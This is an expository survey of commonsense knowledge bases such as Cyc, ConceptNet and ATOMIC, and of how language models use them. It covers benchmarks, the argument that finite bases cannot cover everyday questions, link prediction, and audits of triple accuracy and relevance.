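# Coverage gaps in commonsense knowledge bases, and retrieval as a remedy for language models

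## Commonsense knowledge bases, language models and the tests used to compare them

A commonsense knowledge base is a collection of facts about everyday objects, events and people that a program can consult. Liu and Singh (2004), in *ConceptNet*, give as examples that a lemon is sour, that opening a door usually means turning the doorknob first, and that people may be unhappy with you if you forget their birthday. Speakers and writers seldom state such facts because they assume everyone knows them, so a program processing a text must get them from another source.

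The question "Where would a guest look for bread in an unfamiliar house?" doesn't mention a pantry, but the entry (bread, AtLocation, pantry) in the knowledge base ATOMIC-2020 supplies the missing fact. *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) describes this knowledge base. The entry is a triple, with a head (bread), a relation (AtLocation) and a tail (pantry). Triples are connected when they share a concept, and bread is also the head of (bread, MadeUpOf, dough). The collection can therefore serve as a knowledge graph, a network with concepts as nodes and relations as edges. If C is the set of concepts and R the set of relation types, the graph is a subset of C × R × C.

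Encyclopedic bases such as Wikidata also use triples, but theirs describe particular people, places and works, each with its own identifier. The nodes of a commonsense base are usually free phrases, as *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) points out. So "buy food" and "purchase groceries" can be separate nodes, and a program needs further knowledge of language to connect them.

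The contents of all these bases are fixed before a question arrives. Their builders have to choose what to include, and everyday questions often require knowledge they left out. Researchers have tried to fill these gaps with language models, either by attaching a knowledge graph to the model or by searching a large store of text and giving the model the results.

### Cyc, ConceptNet and ATOMIC

Cyc is the oldest of the large bases. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, and its staff write the entries by hand in CycL, a formal logic. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain that the staff found facts to enter by reading random pieces of text and looking for places where the writer had rightly relied on the reader to resolve an ambiguity. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is replaced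 with "roof", it refers to the barn. Readers can tell because they know that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. The staff then generalised each fact as far as it stayed true by default ("animals have heads") and filed it under the contexts in which it holds.

Writing in logic lets Cyc draw conclusions that nobody entered. Lenat and Marcus work through the case of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Among the rules that bear on the answer is "people love their children":

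(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

According to other rules, a daughter is a child, a first step is a significant accomplishment, learning of a loved one's accomplishment makes a person happy, and happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. The chain of steps also serves as an explanation. It is a strong argument but not a proof, because each rule has exceptions.

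General rules also greatly reduce the number of entries needed. Recording separately that moose are not mice, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take on the order of a hundred million entries. Cyc's staff instead pointed the program to the Linnaean taxonomy and added one rule telling it to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other. The number of entries in Cyc is therefore a poor guide to how many questions it can answer.

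Lenat and Marcus estimate that building Cyc took 2,000 person-years over four decades. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the cost at $200 million for some 30 million assertions, and judges that the project failed because the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. According to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), work on Cyc continues but access is restricted, and the open version, OpenCyc, contained only a small fraction of the whole. Hwang and colleagues had to leave Cyc out of their comparison of knowledge bases because the research licence had ended and a commercial one cost over $1 million. Experiments with language models mostly use the free alternatives.

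The best known of these is ConceptNet, which grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The project's founders reasoned that since even children have commonsense knowledge, any member of the public could contribute some. Starting in 2000, more than 14,000 volunteers filled in blanks on a website ("A knife is used for ..."), producing about 700,000 English sentences. Liu and Singh then used extraction rules to turn the sentences into triples, which became the first ConceptNet. They describe its contents as defeasible, meaning often but not always true. For example, people often get hurt when they fall off a bicycle, but some don't.

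Later versions merged this material with other resources. Those used in *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) include Wiktionary, the lexical database WordNet, part of OpenCyc, and online games whose players enter common knowledge as they play. Everything was mapped to 36 core relations, such as UsedFor, PartOf and HasPrerequisite. Wiktionary supplied most of the edges, so a large part of the graph concerns words and their translations more than the world. A node is normally a word or phrase that isn't separated by meaning, so "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb share one node. A triple also cannot express the variables and conditions that a rule in Cyc can. Chaudhri and colleagues call the format "awkward, or insufficiently expressive" for general-purpose knowledge.

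ATOMIC covers what people want, feel and do before and after an event, which is knowledge that ConceptNet has little of. To build it, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) collected about 24,000 common event phrases from stories, books and other text, and replaced the people in them with variables, as in "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee". Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) then answered questions about each event, such as what PersonX needs to do beforehand, what PersonX will want to do next and how PersonY feels. The answers fill nine relations. In the coffee example, PersonX needs to put coffee in the filter, wants to add cream and sugar, gets thanked, and comes across as helpful. Up to three workers answered for each relation and gave up to four answers each, so the answers can include alternatives. For example, someone who drinks coffee may have brewed it or bought it.

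Sap and colleagues asked people for the knowledge instead of extracting it from existing text because of reporting bias, the tendency of writers to mention what is notable and skip what is obvious. Hwang and colleagues later extended the base into ATOMIC-2020, whose 23 relations also cover physical objects and obstacles to events. They included a selected part of ConceptNet, so the two bases overlap by design. AtLocation, the relation in the bread example, is one of the relations that kept their ConceptNet meaning.

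### Knowledge in the parameters of a language model

A language model contains no list of facts. It is a neural network with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, and training sets these values so that the network predicts text well. In the common left-to-right design the model gives a sequence of words w₁, ..., w_N the probability

p(w₁, ..., w_N) = ∏ p(w_t | w₁, ..., w_{t−1}),

the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it. During training an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word more probable. A model that reliably continues "Dante was born in" with "Florence" must have come to encode the connection somehow, although no single entry holds it.

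In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested whether language models know the facts in knowledge bases. They counted a model as knowing a triple if it could fill the blank in a sentence expressing that triple. For each ConceptNet triple, they found an Open Mind sentence containing both head and tail, hid the tail, and checked how highly the model ranked the missing word. A model may fail on one phrasing and succeed on another, so the scores are a lower bound on what the model knows. On open-domain questions rewritten as fill-in-the-blank sentences, BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, ranked the right word in its top ten 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a supervised system made for the task.

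In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained versions of one model, T5, to answer trivia questions from their parameters, with no text to consult. They compared this to a closed-book exam. The score on the TriviaQA test set rose from 29.1 with 220 million parameters to 50.1 with 11 billion.

Later work has tried to measure how much knowledge a model can store. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate of about two bits per parameter when training presents each fact 1,000 times, and one bit when it presents each fact 100 times. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter using a different method. The dependence on repetition matters for common sense because training data will seldom include the statement that people keep bread in the pantry if writers seldom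 make it. Applying this result to common sense is an inference, since the two-bit estimate comes from synthetic facts, and a model can also learn a regularity from sentences that presuppose it.

Facts stored in a language model are harder to change than triples in a knowledge base. Roberts and colleagues noted that ordinary training does not guarantee that a model will learn a particular fact, and provides no direct way to update or remove one. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) reports that further training on new documents can make a model memorise them, but often makes it much worse at unrelated tasks it used to do well. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reviews experiments in which models could recite newly trained facts but could not use them in combination with others. Training on varied paraphrases helps,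 but the paraphrases have to be produced first. A model trained on "A is B" also does not automatically answer "B is A", a result that *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) lists among the limits of keeping knowledge in parameters.

Knowledge editing is meant to avoid retraining by changing only the parameters that seem to hold a given fact. Researchers still dispute whether facts are stored in such specific places. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that any change to the parameters inevitably affects other stored knowledge. As edits accumulate, they often lead to what *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes as catastrophic forgetting. Training and editing also apply to only one model, so they have to be repeated when a new model replaces it.

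### Consulting an outside source with a frozen model

The alternative is to use a frozen model, whose parameters stay unchanged while engineers add or train other parts around it. In the simplest arrangement, a program searches a store of text when the question arrives, finds a sentence such as "People keep bread in the pantry", and places it in the model's input along with the question. If θ stands for the parameters, q for the question, a for an answer and z for the retrieved text, the model computes p_θ(a | q, z) instead of p_θ(a | q), with the same θ. Roberts and colleagues compare answering with retrieved text to taking an open-book exam.

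With retrieval, correcting a fact means editing a sentence in the store, and other models can use the same store. Each question requires a search and a longer input, and retrieval helps only if the store contains something useful and the search finds it. As *Co-LMLM* (2026) observes, most retrieval methods add text and leave the knowledge in the parameters largely intact, so a retrieved sentence can contradict what the model learned in training. *Co-LMLM* instead moves facts into an external index during the original training, so it cannot use an existing model as it stands.

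A language model is "frozen" if its own parameters stay fixed, even if other parts of the system are trained. Some systems train the component that ranks the stored texts, and others train a small network that feeds a knowledge graph into the model. If a system also trains the language model on the benchmark's questions, the model is not frozen, and any gain may come partly from that training.

### The benchmarks

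Researchers compare these methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. How good a score is depends on the number of answer choices, since 60% accuracy is close to guessing on a true/false test but far above it on a test with eight options.

| Benchmark | Task | Choices | Chance score | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Answer an everyday question | 5 | 20% | Crowdworkers write them from ConceptNet triples |
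| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Judge an everyday statement or yes/no question | 2 | 50% | Players of an online game write them to mislead a language model |
| OpenBookQA | Answer an elementary science question | 4 | 25% | Crowdworkers write them from a short "book" of science facts |
| ARC | Answer a school science question | Mostly 4 | About 25% | School examinations |
| PIQA | Pick the action that achieves a practical goal | 2 | 50% | Crowdworkers write them, with a website of how-to guides as inspiration |
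| WinoGrande | Decide which of two nouns or names fills a blank | 2 | 50% | Crowdworkers write paired sentences; a filter removes those with easy word cues |
| QASC | Answer a science question that needs two facts | 8 | 12.5% | Crowdworkers combine two facts from a text collection |
| CREAK | Judge a claim about a particular person, place or thing | 2 | 50% | Crowdworkers write claims with the help of Wikipedia |
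| CommonGen | Write a sentence that uses a few given concepts | None | None | Concepts that occur together in image and video captions |

The tests require different kinds of knowledge and different tasks. ARC and QASC rely heavily on school science. CREAK mixes common sense with facts about named entities, which an encyclopedia covers better than ConceptNet. In CommonGen, the model writes a sentence instead of choosing an answer, and the usual scores measure how closely that sentence resembles sentences people wrote.

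Several of these benchmarks are also dated. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) describes large models' performance as near-ideal on existing tests about general concepts, a group that includes CommonsenseQA and PIQA. The same models often failed on the paper's own 15,000 "why" questions about named entities. Adding knowledge can improve scores only slightly on a test that the model nearly solves unaided, and many of the gains in the literature come from older or smaller models.

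Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built the multiple-choice test *CommonsenseQA* from ConceptNet triples. They dropped triples with very general relations, such as RelatedTo, and grouped the rest into sets of three with the same head and relation. In one set, AtLocation linked the head "river" to the tails "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". A crowdworker then wrote three questions that mentioned the river, each with a different tail as its only right answer. For example, the answer to "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" is "bridge". For each question, the worker added a fourth option from ConceptNet with the same relation to the head, and made up a fifth. Other workers checked the results, which left 12,247 questions. In 2018, people answered 88.9% of them correctly, and the best model, a version of BERT-large trained on the task, answered 55.9% correctly.

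For nearly every CommonsenseQA question, ConceptNet is thus bound to contain both the concept asked about and the right answer, with an edge between them. It has this advantage on no other benchmark in the table, so a good result on CommonsenseQA is weak evidence that ConceptNet would cover questions from elsewhere.

However, a program cannot find the answer from the matching ConceptNet triple alone, because four of the five options, the right one and three wrong ones, have the same ConceptNet relation to the concept in the question. For example, the answer to "Where would I not want a fox?" is "hen house", and the wrong options include England and mountains, where foxes also live. To choose correctly, a program needs to know that foxes kill hens and that the owner of a hen house would mind, and the triple (fox, AtLocation, hen house) contains neither fact.

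## The argument that a finite collection of facts cannot cover everyday questions

The argument is older than any of these knowledge bases. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, asked how a program would translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing implement or a playpen. Readers choose the playpen because they know a toy box fits in one but not in a writing pen. When colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge, Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia". He thought this was out of the question, partly because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite.

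Recent papers on language models make the claim more briefly, usually as a reason for trying another method. Hwang and colleagues say that hand-built graphs will never cover every situation a language program has to handle, so they train a language model called COMET to write new triples on demand. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning*, describe commonsense knowledge as an "unbounded set of facts and situations" that a single graph with a fixed schema usually cannot cover. Molfese, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *ZEBRA*, call knowledge bases "finite by definition" and conclude that they may lack the exact fact required to answer a question.

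Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Everyday situations are open-ended, so no finite list contains every fact that some question might need.
2. A knowledge base has finitely many entries. Its builders wrote them before the question arrived, using a fixed list of relations.
3. A program that consults the base can get only the facts that someone entered.
4. Therefore some everyday questions need facts that the program cannot get from the base.

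The conclusion follows, but it is weak, because it would still be true of a knowledge base that failed on one question in a million. Bar-Hillel accepted that such failures could be rare in translation, and was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain no sentence like the one about the pen. But a translation service that promised human quality would still need a human editor for the sentences that did occur. He also warned that the last 20% of such a task takes many times the effort of the first 80%. A question-answering program can be useful without being perfect, so its usefulness depends on how often the knowledge base falls short, and on which questions.

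### Four kinds of gap

A program can fail to get what it needs from a base for four different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

Sometimes a knowledge base lacks the relevant fact. Li, Taheri and colleagues (2016), in *Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion*, extracted candidate triples from a sentence about a murder conviction and compared them with ConceptNet. ConceptNet contained (murder, Causes, death) but not (murder, Causes, death sentence). Adding one triple closes this kind of gap.

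In other cases the knowledge base has no relation that expresses the fact. Bar-Hillel's example depends on comparing the sizes of two objects, and none of ATOMIC-2020's 23 relations expresses such a comparison. A contributor could write (toy box, HasProperty, smaller than a playpen), but the comparison would be inside a phrase, with no edge leading to "playpen". Adding a relation is easy, but somebody then has to fill it in for all the concepts it applies to. When Hwang and colleagues added HinderedBy, which links an event to things that could prevent it, crowdworkers had to supply more than 100,000 new triples.

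A knowledge base can also contain a fact without the conditions under which it holds. Lenat and Marcus give the example of standing up and cheering to show approval, which is appropriate at a football game but not in a lecture. A triple has no place for the setting. ATOMIC-2020's HinderedBy relation partly makes up for this by recording, for example, that an allergy to cats may stop someone from adopting one. But the allergy matters less if the person is willing to adopt a tortoise instead, so the exception has its own exceptions, and each needs another entry.

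Finally, the program may miss a fact that the base contains in different words, such as "buy food" when the question mentions "purchase groceries". Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) mention in *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?* that even (fish, AtLocation, water) and (fish, AtLocation, in water) count as different triples. Better matching would recover such facts, so these misses are poor evidence that everyday knowledge is too large to store.

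### Two illustrations of the scale

Suppose a base has 10,000 concepts and 20 relations. Any concept can be the head or the tail, so the number of candidate triples is

10,000 × 20 × 10,000 = 2 billion.

A person judging one candidate a minute, day and night, would need about 3,800 years. The numbers in this example are invented, and real ones are larger. *Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion with Structural and Semantic Context* (Malaviya, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) uses a 100,000-triple part of ConceptNet with 78,088 concepts and 34 relations. The same formula gives about 207 billion candidates, and the graph contains roughly one in two million of them.

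Most of the other candidate triples are nonsense, such as (bread, HasPrerequisite, moose), so an almost empty graph isn't necessarily a bad one. But nobody can go through all the candidates to find the true ones that are missing. Builders collect what contributors happen to think of, and have no list to check it against. Still, the number of candidates is finite, at two billion, and a computer can score them far faster than a person can, so it can look for missing triples automatically.

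The other illustration concerns questions that need several facts at once. Suppose that the base contains each needed fact with probability c, independently of the others. It then contains all n facts that a question needs with probability

P(all n facts present) = cⁿ.

With c = 0.9 and n = 3, the probability that the base contains every fact required to answer a question is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. For more than a quarter of such questions, the base lacks at least one required fact, although it contains nine in ten of the facts. With n = 5, the probability falls to 0.59.

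Real gaps aren't independent, because they cluster around particular concepts. *Augmenting End-to-End Dialog Systems with Commonsense Knowledge* (2017) reports that the concepts in its version of ConceptNet had 4.3 triples each on average, but that more than half had only one. If the base has a single triple about some concept, a question that needs three facts about it will probably find two of them missing. Without the assumption of independence, and with the same coverage c for each of the n facts, the most that can be said is

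max(0, 1 − n(1 − c)) ≤ P(all n facts present) ≤ c.

For c = 0.9 and n = 3, the share of questions with no missing facts lies between 0.7 and 0.9. It is 0.9 if the missing facts all fall on the same tenth of the questions, and 0.7 if no question is missing more than one. Missing facts that cluster on the same questions move the share towards 0.9, so the formula cⁿ tends to overestimate how many questions are affected, but the affected questions are then missing most of the facts they need.

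Coverage also depends on what people ask about. In *Augmenting End-to-End Dialog Systems with Commonsense Knowledge*, an average Twitter message mentioned 2.8 ConceptNet concepts, which together had about 150 triples. That is more than 50 per concept, over ten times the average for the graph. People mostly talk about common things, and ConceptNet has far more triples about those. These counts do not show whether any of the 150 triples is relevant to the message.

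### Why finiteness alone proves little

Bar-Hillel's own example of infinite knowledge points to a weakness in the argument. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Nobody memorises these facts, because they follow from one count and a little arithmetic. Similarly, a knowledge base with general rules and a program that applies them can supply facts that nobody entered, so the third step of the argument is false for such a base.

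Cyc's answer was to infer new facts from the ones it stored. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from Cyc's tens of millions of assertions could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, and that a few more steps could produce trillions of trillions. For example, they ask how many thumbs Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had. A program with a general rule about people's thumbs can answer this without a stored fact about hers.

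This reply applies much less to ConceptNet and ATOMIC. A program can follow a chain of IsA edges from "poodle" to "dog" to "animal", but triples cannot express rules like Cyc's. The argument therefore holds almost unchanged against knowledge bases of this kind, which are the ones researchers usually attach to language models.

Even for Cyc, a huge number of conclusions doesn't guarantee coverage. An infinite set can still leave things out, as the set of even numbers leaves out 7. A rule about thumbs gives one conclusion for every person who has ever lived, but hardly any of these will answer a question that someone actually asks.

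The argument therefore needs a further premise to work against a knowledge base that includes rules. One candidate is that no set of rules people could realistically write and maintain would imply all the facts needed to answer everyday questions. Another is that the rules do imply those facts, but a program cannot derive the relevant ones in the time available. Bar-Hillel relied on the second premise. He accepted that a machine might make the same inferences as a person, but knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the same circumstances. Both premises are claims about what is feasible in practice, and only experience can show whether they are true.

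### What Cyc's record shows

The record mostly supports Bar-Hillel on speed. Cyc originally had a general theorem prover, a program that can in principle work with anything written in its logic. Cyc used it only when no faster method applied. Lenat reports that the prover ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and that the staff switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper. The only effect they noticed was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

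Cyc relies instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, up from 20 in 1989. One handles chains of location, such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Following the chain link by link would be slow, so this reasoner works out and stores all such connections in advance. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. If Cyc is too slow in a new application, the staff ask human experts how they avoid the cumbersome steps, and often write another reasoner based on the answer. This makes inference fast on the kinds of problem that have a reasoner. Other conclusions may follow from the rules but still be out of reach in practice, so the hand-built list of reasoners again limits what the program can answer.

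The evidence on how much effort it takes to write rules is more mixed. Rules like the one about the Linnaean taxonomy save an enormous amount of work, but Lenat and Marcus report that the staff still check each assertion by hand. When an assertion contradicts an existing entry, they usually have to work out that the two hold in different contexts, such as different years. Hiring more people didn't help, since larger teams generally got less done in total.

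Long chains of reasoning also become less reliable, because most of Cyc's rules are only usually true. Cyc often produces arguments of about 100 steps. If each step holds with probability 0.99, independently of the rest, all 100 hold with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. This figure is too low if some steps are certain or if several separate arguments support the same conclusion. Cyc also weighs arguments for and against an answer, but it can still derive conclusions that users shouldn't believe.

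None of these figures shows what share of everyday questions Cyc can answer. They come from its founder, and restricted access has made independent tests difficult. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside the company "lukewarm" and suggests that the system's closed nature may be the reason. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence that the approach itself cannot work.

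Chaudhri and colleagues point to great progress on many of the tasks Lenat had in mind for Cyc, including machine translation and speech understanding, much of it through neural networks. Those tasks evidently did not require a complete set of hand-written rules. Whether such a set would have been enough is still unknown. Forty years of work without a public demonstration of broad coverage makes it likely that writing the rules by hand takes too much effort, but doesn't rule out that some finite set of rules would be enough.

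### Predicting missing triples

Instead of writing more entries, a program can try to guess them from the existing ones. Researchers call this link prediction or knowledge base completion. The method of Li and colleagues turns each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers, by averaging learned vectors for its words. After a further transformation, this gives u₁ for the head and u₂ for the tail. Each relation R has its own matrix of learned values, M_R, and the score of a triple is

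score(head, R, tail) = u₁ᵀ M_R u₂.

A higher score means the triple is more likely to be true. The training data consisted of 100,000 ConceptNet triples and false ones made by replacing the head, relation or tail of a triple with one from another. Because the vectors come from words, the model can score phrases not in ConceptNet, and similar phrases tend to get similar scores. This helps with both differences in wording and missing facts.

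On a test set of half true and half false triples, the model classified 91.7% correctly. A person who tried 100 examples from a similar set got about 95%. Li and colleagues also generated new triples by changing one part of existing ones. An annotator rated the 100 that the model scored highest, on a scale from 0 (makes no sense) to 4 (generally true). Their average rating was 3.20, close to the 3.14 for medium-confidence triples already in ConceptNet. Candidates from Wikipedia sentences averaged 2.78. Some of these were good, such as (bus, IsA, public transportation), but the model also gave a fairly high score to (bus, CapableOf, train service).

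Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the 91.7% is weak evidence of an ability to discover new facts. They compared the true test triples with the training data and judged that about 87% were minor rewordings of triples in it, sometimes with a different relation. For example, (egg, IsA, food) was in the test set and (egg, IsA, type of food) was in the training set. They then retested a neural network from the same 2016 work and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. F1 was 0.95 on the third of the test triples closest to the training data and 0.72 on the third furthest from it, so link prediction is most reliable for facts that add little to what the knowledge base already contains.

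ConceptNet's sparseness is another problem. In the part that Malaviya and colleagues used, a concept had 1.25 incoming edges on average, compared with 17 in a standard extract from the encyclopedic base Freebase. When they thinned out the Freebase graph, a strong prediction method quickly lost accuracy. To compensate for ConceptNet's sparseness, they added over 120,000 artificial edges between phrases with similar meanings and represented phrases with vectors from the language model BERT. BERT's vectors generally helped more than the graph's structure did, so much of the improvement came from knowledge outside the base.

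Missing triples also distort the tests. If a model predicts a true triple that the graph lacks, the automatic score counts it as an error, so Malaviya and colleagues also had people judge the predictions. However good the predictions become, they use only the relations the base already has, so such a model cannot add a comparison of sizes or restrict a fact to football games.

### Generalising from instances to concepts

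Another way to make a triple cover more situations is to replace its specific terms with more general ones. *CAR* (Wang, Fang et al., 2023) does this automatically, generating many abstract versions of each triple. For example, the ATOMIC event "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee" could become "PersonX prepares a drink for PersonY". PersonX still gets thanked, and the triple now also applies to tea and hot chocolate without separate entries.

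Wang and colleagues train a language model on practice questions generated from the enlarged base. The wrong answers usually come from other triples chosen at random, and some are actually right, but the base lacks the triple that would show it. Adding the abstract versions lets the program detect and exclude more of these. The resulting model did better than earlier methods on commonsense benchmarks it had not been trained on, and better than the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT. Since the method trains the language model, the results don't show how the larger base would affect a frozen one.

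A statement can stop being true when it is made more general. Making coffee requires putting coffee in the filter, but preparing a drink does not. Cyc's staff face the same problem when they generalise by hand. Lenat and Marcus describe how "different horses don't share a leg" becomes "different physical objects don't share physical parts", which is still true by default. Generalising further would be a mistake, because different objects often share an owner or a country of origin. Choosing the right level of generality takes knowledge about the case at hand, which the knowledge base may lack.

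### The proposal for a new community-built resource

Chaudhri and colleagues think the solution is a better knowledge base. Their 2025 paper came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers, who wanted an open collection of knowledge modules run by a nonprofit foundation. The collection would be modeled on Hugging Face, a website where developers share machine-learning models. An engineer could install a module about space or time, for example, with one command, as with an ordinary software library. The modules would use languages more expressive than triples, and would record the source of each piece of knowledge and the contexts in which it applies.

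This would address the missing relations and missing conditions that link prediction does not cover. An open licence would avoid the access problems that held Cyc back and let outsiders measure coverage. So far, it is only a plan. The paper notes that knowledge written in one formal language is hard to use in a system built for another, so modules from different groups might not work together. It also suggests using language models to draft entries, which would take much less work than writing them by hand. But the researchers consider human review indispensable, so the resource could grow only as fast as people can check the drafts.

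## How many facts are missing and how many are wrong

Researchers estimate how much of a knowledge base is wrong by asking people to judge a random sample of its triples. Estimating how much is missing is harder, because nobody has a complete list of everyday facts to compare it with. Researchers instead compare it with something else that people wrote, such as another knowledge base or a set of test questions, and the estimate depends heavily on which source they choose.

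### An audit of four knowledge bases

Hwang and colleagues carried out the first large side-by-side check in 2020. They drew 3,000 random triples from each of four bases: ATOMIC-2020, the original ATOMIC, ConceptNet, and TransOMCS, a much larger base that a program extracted from web text. They turned each triple into a readable phrase, replacing AtLocation, for example, with "located or found at/in/on". Three crowdworkers then rated it as always or often true, sometimes or likely true, far-fetched or never true, or invalid. Workers could decline to judge a triple about something they didn't know. The researchers accepted a triple if most of its raters thought it at least sometimes true.

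| Knowledge base | Triples | Accepted | Rejected | No judgment | Acceptable triples (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC-2020 | 1.33 million | 91.3% | 6.5% | 2.2% | 1.2 million |
| ConceptNet, commonsense part | 0.30 million | 88.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 0.27 million |
| ATOMIC | 0.88 million | 88.5% | 10.0% | 1.5% | 0.78 million |
| TransOMCS | 18.48 million | 41.7% | 53.4% | 4.9% | 7.7 million |

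The three bases that rely mainly on human contributors are about equally accurate. The differences between ATOMIC and ATOMIC-2020 were not statistically significant, and raters often disagreed, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. TransOMCS is far less accurate, and raters rejected more of its triples than they accepted.

Acceptance rates in ConceptNet vary widely between relations. Raters accepted 96.3% of its UsedFor and Desires triples, 89.4% for AtLocation, 77.5% for HasA and only 71.9% for PartOf. Some of the rejected triples were too specialised for the raters, such as one about the bacterium klebsiella. Raters also rejected triples from other knowledge bases that were unusual but not necessarily wrong. When Hwang and colleagues built ATOMIC-2020, they asked workers for creative uses of objects as well as normal ones, and got answers such as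 wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. Raters tended to call these far-fetched, which helps explain why ATOMIC-2020's ObjectUse relation scored 82.3%.

Other checks of ConceptNet give somewhat different results. *From Knowledge Augmentation to Multi-tasking* (2022) cites an older evaluation in which people judged 15.5% of the assertions false or vague. *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* (2021) reports that 96.0% of the assertions it sampled are at least sometimes true, but the sample covered only 200 prominent subjects, such as well-known animals and occupations. Contributors probably make fewer mistakes about these subjects.

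The 300,000 triples in the audit are also only a small part of ConceptNet, whose full version has 3.4 million in English. About 90% of those are taxonomic or lexical, meaning they classify things or link words that are synonyms or loosely related. It's debatable whether facts like "a dog is an animal" count as common sense. But only about 340,000 triples cover everything else, including what objects are for, where people keep them and what events lead to, so the total is a poor measure of how much ConceptNet can help answer everyday questions.

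### Triples that are false, sometimes true or irrelevant

An accepted triple can still mislead a program, because raters only had to think it was true sometimes. In every human-written base that has triples about social interaction, most of the accepted ones were rated "sometimes or likely" rather than "always or often". Hwang and colleagues give the example of someone who may be unable to write stories because they can't read. That is a reasonable guess about a stranger, but wrong about a person who has written stories before.

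A triple can also be true without being worth mentioning. To measure this, *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* asked people whether they would include a fact if they had two minutes to explain its subject to a child. Raters would have included 79.2% of the triples they saw from ConceptNet, but only 36.0% of those from TupleKB, a base of science facts, although 92.0% of TupleKB's triples were at least sometimes true. For example, TupleKB's top entries for "elephant" include having skin cells and cell membranes.

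Whether a triple is relevant depends on the text or question it is retrieved for. *ComFact* (Gao, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) measured this for ATOMIC-2020, using dialogues, short stories and film summaries. For each line of text, a program looked up triples whose heads used the same informative words, and kept the five tails per head closest in meaning to the passage. Pairs of crowdworkers then judged whether the facts were relevant. Depending on the source of the text, both workers called 17% to 32% of the triples always relevant and 39% to 63% irrelevant. For example, when someone in a dialogue says "good luck", matching the word "good" brings up the irrelevant triple that good is used for destroying evil.

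Word matching also misses triples that would help. A fact about going to college is relevant when a speaker mentions studying medicine, but the two share no words. Searching by similarity of meaning finds some of these, and 22% to 35% of the triples it added were always relevant. Gao and colleagues got much better results by training models on the workers' judgments, though these models still did worse than people.

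The passages came from conversations and stories, so the shares may differ for benchmark questions. The program had also already discarded the least similar tails, so plain word matching would probably have done worse than these figures suggest. Builders can remove false triples from a base in advance and add conditions to those that are only sometimes true, but they can't remove irrelevant ones, because the same triple may be relevant to another question. Irrelevant triples can do harm. *MMCOMET* (Kim, Cabral and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding ATOMIC-2020 triples to the input of two Qwen3 models lowered their accuracy on questions about images by 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points.

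### The trade between size and accuracy

In *TransOMCS*, Zhang, Khashabi and colleagues (2020) tried to build a knowledge base far larger than volunteers could write. They started with about 207,000 ConceptNet triples and 37.9 million grammatically analysed pieces of text. When the head and tail of a known triple occurred in the same piece of text, their program recorded the grammatical path between them. It kept the most distinctive paths, an average of 2.8 for each relation, and then collected every pair of phrases that one of these paths connected anywhere in the text. This produced 18,481,607 triples, nearly all new.

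Inferring facts from grammatical patterns can produce false ones. ConceptNet has a triple for the fact that a song is used for singing, and in "they sang the song", "song" is the object of "sang". If a program inferred from this that the object of a verb is used for the action, it would conclude from "they broke the window" that windows are used for breaking.

At the rates in the audit, TransOMCS has about 7.7 million acceptable triples and 9.9 million that raters would reject. ATOMIC-2020 has about 1.2 million acceptable triples and fewer than 90,000 bad ones. TransOMCS therefore has over six times as many acceptable triples, but a program that picks one at random is more likely to get a bad one. If it picks five at random, the probability that all five are acceptable is

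0.417⁵ ≈ 0.01 for TransOMCS and 0.913⁵ ≈ 0.63 for ATOMIC-2020.

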